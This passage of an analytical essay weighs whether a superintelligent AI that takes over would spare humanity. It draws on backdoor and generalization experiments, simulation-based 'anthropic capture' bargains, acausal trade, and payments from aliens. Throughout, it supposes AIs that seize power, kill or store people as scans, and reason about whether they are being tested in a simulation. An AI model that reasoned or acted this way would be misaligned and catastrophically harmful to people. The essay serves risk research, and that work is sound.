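The same training can also have opposite effects in different contexts. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes a model trained on the kind goals of the good robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When researchers told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film. A superintelligence that has just taken over the world will be in a situation unlike any in its training examples, so this result weakens the case for relying on it to care slightly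 about human survival.

Anthropic trained one model on documents that explained a taste in cheese by a love of affordable things, and another on documents that explained it by a love of America. It then trained both on the same examples of cheese preferences, and they learned different broader values. So an AI that treats people well might value people themselves, or something that has so far gone along with treating them well. But the experiment also shows that developers have some control over which value the model learns.

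Gao and Wolitzky (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Training for Alignment*. In their model, a trainer chooses what an agent must do in some situations. The agent follows its training there and acts on its own altered preferences everywhere else. Training helps in new situations if the agent's preferences can take only certain forms. If they can take any form, that benefit vanishes, because good behaviour in training then puts no limit on what the agent wants elsewhere. Christiano and Soares disagree about much the same thing. Christiano expects kindness to be among the common forms, while Soares thinks there are far too many possible forms for training to pick out the right one.

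Present AI assistants seem to behave in humanlike ways by default, according to Anthropic, although developers also encourage this. The human example is therefore more relevant to AI than it would be to a mind with no connection to people. Kindness is still not certain, because human writing also contains cruel characters and many stories about murderous machines.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models fairly well aligned. He would probably even trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection more than what a typical human would want. But he remains very worried about future systems.

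This evidence makes some concern for people more plausible than it would be in an AI trained on nothing human, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular probability that the concern will last in a superintelligence. The tests measure how often models do harmful things, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rightly warns that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not therefore 95 percent nice. A model can stop blackmailing people without becoming willing to give up a galaxy for them.

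### Survival without control

An AI that cares slightly about people might keep them alive, but it wouldn't give them back control of the future. If it reserved a billionth of its resources for humanity, it would keep the rest. If it gave people the whole reserve and spent none of it on waiting, they would own 20 galaxies, or about 250 stars for each person now alive. More likely, it would spend most of the reserve on waiting, and people would get a planet, a shelter or a computer. An AI that compared the two uses of a star, and valued its own a hundred times as highly as the human one, would never hand over a star that people didn't need.

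Carl Shulman objected to Soares that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that warning them of near-certain death would mislead them if the more likely outcome were a small but safe share of the universe. Soares doubts that people would still hold those priorities after reflection. He and Yudkowsky think confining humanity to a terrarium would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, but they write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone.

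Shulman is right that death and loss of control are separate predictions that need separate evidence. The evidence that an AI might care slightly about humans mainly concerns whether it would kill them. A takeover removes human control by definition, and anyone the AI spared would depend on its goodwill for as long as it held power. Greenblatt expects the future after a takeover to be much worse even if nobody dies. Christiano considers the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent, and he also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilization, not merely survive.

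## An AI offered payment for sparing humanity

An AI that gives human survival no weight could still spare people if somebody else paid it to. Greenblatt's estimates lean heavily on such offers. In the earlier condition w > p, where p is the price of sparing Earth as a share of the AI's resources and w is the most it would give up, an indifferent AI had w = 0. An offer of payment raises w. If the AI sees a probability q that someone will reward it with a share G of what it owns, and it values every unit of resources equally, then

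w = q × G

Suppose that the AI would have to give up a billionth of its resources to spare Earth, and that the reward is equal to a thousandth of them. The AI should accept if its chance of getting the reward is better than one in a million. If it had to give up a tenth of its resources, even a certain reward of a thousandth would not be enough.

People on Earth can't pay the AI to spare humanity, because it could take whatever they own and nobody could punish it for breaking its word, as *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out. The payment has to come from someone whose property the AI can't take.

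### Aliens who buy people

The simplest potential buyer is an alien civilization that the AI meets as it expands. Aliens who care about other species might offer the AI a star in exchange for the humans who built it, and an AI that foresaw such offers would want to preserve humans so it could sell them.

The AI could wait a long time to make a sale to aliens. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have taken Earth. Two civilizations that far apart would take at least 50 million years to meet, even if both set out now at nearly the speed of light. A patient AI might not mind the wait, but an impatient one would see no value in a sale so far in the future.

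The AI also wouldn't need to keep a living planet for these customers. In the comments under Matolcsi's essay, Soares argues that a sale to local aliens is more likely than any of the stranger deals below, and he expects the AI to sell stored copies of human minds. It could scan everyone and then use Earth as it liked. Soares thinks "the AIs will kill us all" is a fair summary of that outcome.

### Simulators who test AIs

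In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on an internet message board that the payment could also come from humans in a luckier future. Turchin (2021) quotes the plan in *Message to Any Future AI*. Nelson publicly promised that if people built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the rogue AI that might have taken over instead, and would switch off the simulated AI if it destroyed its simulated humans. A real rogue AI that knew of the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the simulated one. Nelson also planned to ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have worked best, and then act as if he had made that one.

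Turchin thinks the plan's weak point is that the rogue AI has to believe that people could have built a friendly AI, that Nelson would have access to it, and that the friendly AI could model the rogue AI.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for the general idea that an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation will behave in ways the simulators would reward. ("Anthropic" reasoning draws conclusions from one's own existence as an observer, here about which world one is probably in.) Two years later he proposed a related approach, the "Hail Mary", in which developers give their AI the goal of following the lead of other superintelligences that may exist elsewhere. Unlike Nelson's plan, which requires only an AI that has heard of it, this approach requires developers to install a goal successfully. Turchin addresses his article directly to future AIs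 and gives about 40 arguments for sparing people. He estimates that publishing it improved humanity's chance of survival by roughly 1 percent, which seems high for one document.

Nelson's promise is a threat, and Soares argues that a sensible AI ignores threats because giving in to them invites more. Matolcsi agrees that threats might fail and thinks making them would be wrong anyway. His version offers a reward instead, and even an AI that turns it down might get a server to run on.

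### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi proposes that if humanity keeps control of its AI and spreads through space, it should simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI. When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it has to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people otherwise unharmed, and rewrite itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real, and trying to find out counts as failing. An AI that passes gets ten real planets.

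Let q be the probability that a young AI gives to being in such a simulation. If it is in the real world, sparing Earth costs it one planet and earns nothing. If it is in a simulation, sparing Earth costs it nothing real and earns ten planets. It should accept when

10 × q > 1 × (1 − q)

which means q > 1/11, or about 9 percent. An AI that thinks the odds are even gains 4.5 planets on average by accepting, while one that puts q at 5 percent loses about half a planet. Matolcsi would pay only two planets to an AI that killed most people but left some population alive and free, or that kept everybody only as software. For two planets, q would have to be above one third.

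The AI can estimate q by counting. Suppose that a share *a* of civilizations like ours keep control of their AIs, and that each of these runs *k* simulations of a takeover. For every 1 − a real takeovers there are a × k simulated ones, so

q = ak / (ak + 1 − a)

If half of all civilizations keep control and each runs two simulations, q is two thirds. If only one in a hundred keeps control, q falls to 2 percent and the AI should refuse ten planets. The simulators could then run more simulations or pay more for each. For an AI that wants as many planets as possible, only the total payment matters: a thousand simulations at ten planets each are worth as much to it as one at 10,000. Soares concludes that the simulations are unnecessary. Matolcsi keeps them because the first AI to take over might not reason this way, and might be swayed more by the thought that it is probably in a simulation.

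A more serious problem is that the AI would lose far more than one planet by sparing Earth. By Ord's figures, a year's delay puts three galaxies out of reach, and Matolcsi accepts that this is worth much more than ten planets. The loss could be larger if other civilizations are expanding towards ours, because they would take territory the AI was late to reach. If the nearest is 100 million light years away, he estimates that the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of its resources for each year of delay.

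The table shows the total share of its own resources that each successful civilization would have to pay to make sparing people worthwhile. It assumes that the payers and the AIs hold equally large territories and that the AIs value each galaxy equally.

| Share of civilizations that keep control | To cover a month's delay | To cover a year's delay | To cover a year's delay with expanding aliens |
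|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 17 trillionths | 200 trillionths | 10 billionths |
| 1 in 100 | 1.7 billionths | 20 billionths | 1 millionth |
| 1 in a million | 17 millionths | 0.02% | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.7% | 20% | 10 times everything they own |

Matolcsi thinks humanity would quite easily set aside one part in ten million for this. That covers every case in the first row and the first two in the second. So the bargain can work even if civilizations like ours are quite unlikely to succeed, but not if their success is extremely unlikely.

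### Trade without contact

Matolcsi regards his plan as a form of *acausal trade*, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices. Other branches of reality provide the usual example. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which many physicists reject, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch, and nothing can pass between branches afterwards. Suppose that people keep control of their AI in one branch and that an AI which wants paperclips takes over in another. The trade would go like this:

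1. The surviving humans work out what kinds of AI took over elsewhere, and what those AIs want.
2. They predict which of those AIs spare their humans.
3. They make paperclips in their own branch on behalf of the AIs that do, and none for the AIs that don't.
4. The paperclip AI, which can work all this out too, spares its humans so that more paperclips will exist in the survivors' branch.

No message or payment passes between the branches. Each side acts as it does because it expects the other's action to depend on its own. The AI must care about paperclips it will never see, and each side must be able to predict the other well enough that neither would gain by cheating.

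In an earlier essay on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, Soares argued that understanding acausal trade would not make a superintelligence generous, as some people had hoped. Even an AI that understands such trade perfectly trades only when it ends up with more of what it wants. It won't give half the universe to people who would give back less than half, and people can't use the share it gave them to compensate it. Matolcsi accepts both points. He asks for one planet, and the payment comes from worlds where humans won without the AI's help.

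That makes the bargain a transfer from lucky humans to unlucky ones. As one commenter observed, it would leave humanity with fewer planets in total. The survivors give up ten planets in their own world to save one Earth in another, which is a bad deal for anyone who just adds up value across worlds. Matolcsi wants to make it anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

### Whether there are survivors to pay

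Soares doubts that humans keep control in enough branches to buy safety for the rest. An estimate that humanity has a 20 percent chance of keeping control may only reflect uncertainty about how hard the problem is. If it is very hard, people fail in nearly every branch, and the AI that takes over has almost nobody to trade with. In his illustration, if survival required 75 coin tosses to all come up heads, only one branch in 38 billion trillion would survive. With about 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach of each branch, the survivors could hand over everything they own and still buy each losing branch only about a twentieth of a star.

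Matolcsi and Greenblatt think this figure is far too pessimistic. Small random events determine who is born, who falls ill and which politician hears a good argument. Greenblatt supposes that one safety researcher's life's work reduces the risk of takeover by one part in ten billion. A single quantum event several decades ago could determine whether such a person exists, so 75 such events should change the odds far more than Soares allows. Matolcsi adds that anyone who believed in odds of 2⁻⁷⁵ would do more good by buying mosquito nets.

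This argument rebuts the 2⁻⁷⁵ figure, but the survivors still couldn't pay for much delay. If only one branch in ten billion survives, paying for a month's delay would take 17 percent of everything they own, and they couldn't afford a year's. Greenblatt acknowledges that such odds would make trade difficult.

Soares agrees that 75 well-chosen events would very likely have been enough 50 years ago, but he guesses that they would not be enough now. Going further back brings in more survivors, but they have many more doomed populations to rescue and less reason to feel that any of those populations are their own people. They would also have trouble telling which of those populations existed.

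Matolcsi later described the plan as insurance. Young civilizations, including alien ones, don't yet know whether they will keep control of their AIs. Each would like a policy under which those that succeed rescue those that fail, so each has a reason to honour it if it succeeds. Greenblatt guesses that evolved life ends up with about half of all resources, and thinks even a thousandth would be plenty to prevent the worst slaughter. If the survivors held only a thousandth, making up for a year's delay would take about a five-millionth of their resources.

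Soares objects that the premiums would be high because civilizations would tend to fail together. If alignment is too hard for us, it is probably too hard for most civilizations like ours, and the only members of the pool able to pay would be far more competent than we are and have little need to share a policy with us. He compares humans who take credit for being rescued by them to a child who watches a firefighter save a woman and says, "I would have done that too." The rescuers might also find it simpler to recreate a lost civilization in a simulation than to pay the AI that destroyed it, which would not help people who wanted to go on living on Earth.

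On this point, a pool of payers drawn from all civilizations looks stronger than one limited to near-copies of ourselves. Near-copies may well be too rare to help, but the wider pool needs only a small fraction of all civilizations to succeed. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* allows that most civilizations may have better uses for their money, but that a tiny fraction of willing payers could still be enough.

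### Whether they would spend it on us

Survivors with enough resources to make the payment might not want to. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so spreading planets across worlds would be a waste. Matolcsi replies that not everyone has to agree. If everyone alive received an equal share of the reachable universe, 80 people could pledge a hundred-millionth of it by giving up their whole shares. That would be enough to make up for the year's delay if there are expanding aliens and half of all civilizations succeed.

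The people who make the pledge would have to keep it long after the danger had passed. One commenter compared them to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, then grows up and ignores the vow. Matolcsi thinks the adult might well honour it if the child had pledged only a hundred-millionth of the money. Another commenter advised against any firm commitment, since acausal trade may expose people to kinds of blackmail that nobody yet understands. Matolcsi accepted this and weakened his promise. He now says he will push for the plan and help pay for it unless somebody finds a serious reason not to.

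The AI doesn't need to be certain that survivors will keep their promise. If it thinks they are as likely to break it as to keep it, doubling the promised reward makes up for the doubt.

### Whether the AI could see through it

Despite the word "bamboozle" in his title, Matolcsi admits that his plan contains no trick beyond paying the AI. The plan does require that the AI be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Soares at first thought the AI could tell them apart, because the simulators would have to guess which AIs really arise out of an enormous number of possible ones. Nearly all of their guesses would be AIs that exist only in simulations, so a real AI could be confident that it was real.

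Matolcsi talked him out of this while they were settling the terms of a bet on the question. The simulators could hide, watch a planet in their territory where life had evolved naturally, and wait for its inhabitants to build a dangerous AI, so they wouldn't have to invent anybody. That AI would be as real as any other, and it could not rule out that someone was watching.

Soares conceded the point but argued that the scheme then becomes a sale to local aliens again. Hidden watchers who would pay two stars to an AI that gives one star to its makers could instead reveal themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers the second. He also conceded that aliens acting under something like an insurance contract might make up a real share of the buyers, though he still expects many to buy on a whim.

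### Rival bids

An AI that is open to offers to spare humanity may also receive competing offers. One could come from the AI itself, which, after taking over, could simulate its earlier self and reward the copies for ignoring people. Matolcsi answers that the expense is in the rewards, not the simulations, and that an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to pay ten of them to gain one, while people who badly want Earth to survive do. Soares imagines distant AIs that would pay to have Earth's matter turned into staples. Matolcsi expects few such bidders to outbid humans, because there is nothing already on Earth that they want to protect.

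His reply is much weaker for AIs that would cooperate in return for little. For an AI that only wants to survive, Matolcsi suggested a more ambitious offer: certain survival if it hands power to a successor that serves humanity, a 50 percent chance if it only spares people, and at most 25 percent if it harms them needlessly. Greenblatt pointed out that others could make similar demands of the same AI, so securing its cooperation would require offering more and more until the deal was no longer favorable. Matolcsi agreed that this made the offer less likely to work.

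Another commenter worried that an AI persuaded by such arguments would fall for any stranger's story about a huge reward, and so would never take over the world. Turchin replied that killing people is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares them can still kill them later if it finds a reason to.

Bidders may also want the people themselves, for purposes those people would hate. The highest offer could come from a collector who would store human minds without ever running them, or from aliens who want a zoo. Soares expects the outcome to be weird rather than nice, with humans perhaps altered to suit their buyers' tastes.

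Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would pay to have a powerless group of humans killed or treated in some way as bad as death. The exception he mentions is a threat, in which someone pays the AI to hurt people to pressure whoever cares about them. His doubt is a fair answer to the fear of hostile bidders, but a weaker one to the collector, who wishes people no harm and would be content with a recording, which also takes the AI the fewest resources to supply. Friendly payers would have to make living people worth more to the AI than copies, as Matolcsi does by paying ten planets for living people and two for copies.

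### Accepting in time

None of these offers helps people if the AI considers it too late. An industry that doubles every year could make Earth too hot for people in about ten years, long before the AI had explored space or met anyone. Greenblatt notes that sparing people sets the AI back most during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant minds. The distant minds would know this, and if they expect the young AI to act the same way whatever they do, they have no reason to pay it. He thinks a binding promise from humanity might solve this problem, though aliens or other branches would have to make similar promises.

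Matolcsi's plan would work only within an even narrower range of AI ability. The AI must be clever enough to take the argument seriously and change its own goals reliably, but not yet clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. Some AIs might never take the argument seriously, just as plenty of shrewd people would refuse to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators they have never seen.

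An undecided AI could keep people alive for now, reconsider the offers once it had a much better mind, and kill everyone later if the offers turned out to be worthless. It wouldn't have to give up any sunlight until it built its swarm. One commenter pointed out that keeping people alive would still slow its start, which is most of what it would lose by sparing them. It could avoid much of that delay by storing scans of people instead.

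Payment would protect people least while the AI was fighting for power. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed, but a few planets are worth far less to the AI than a better chance of becoming the one that gets the whole universe. He thinks it probably wouldn't bother to bomb Papua New Guinea, but he concedes that his offer would not stop it from destroying the United States if that brought it closer to power.
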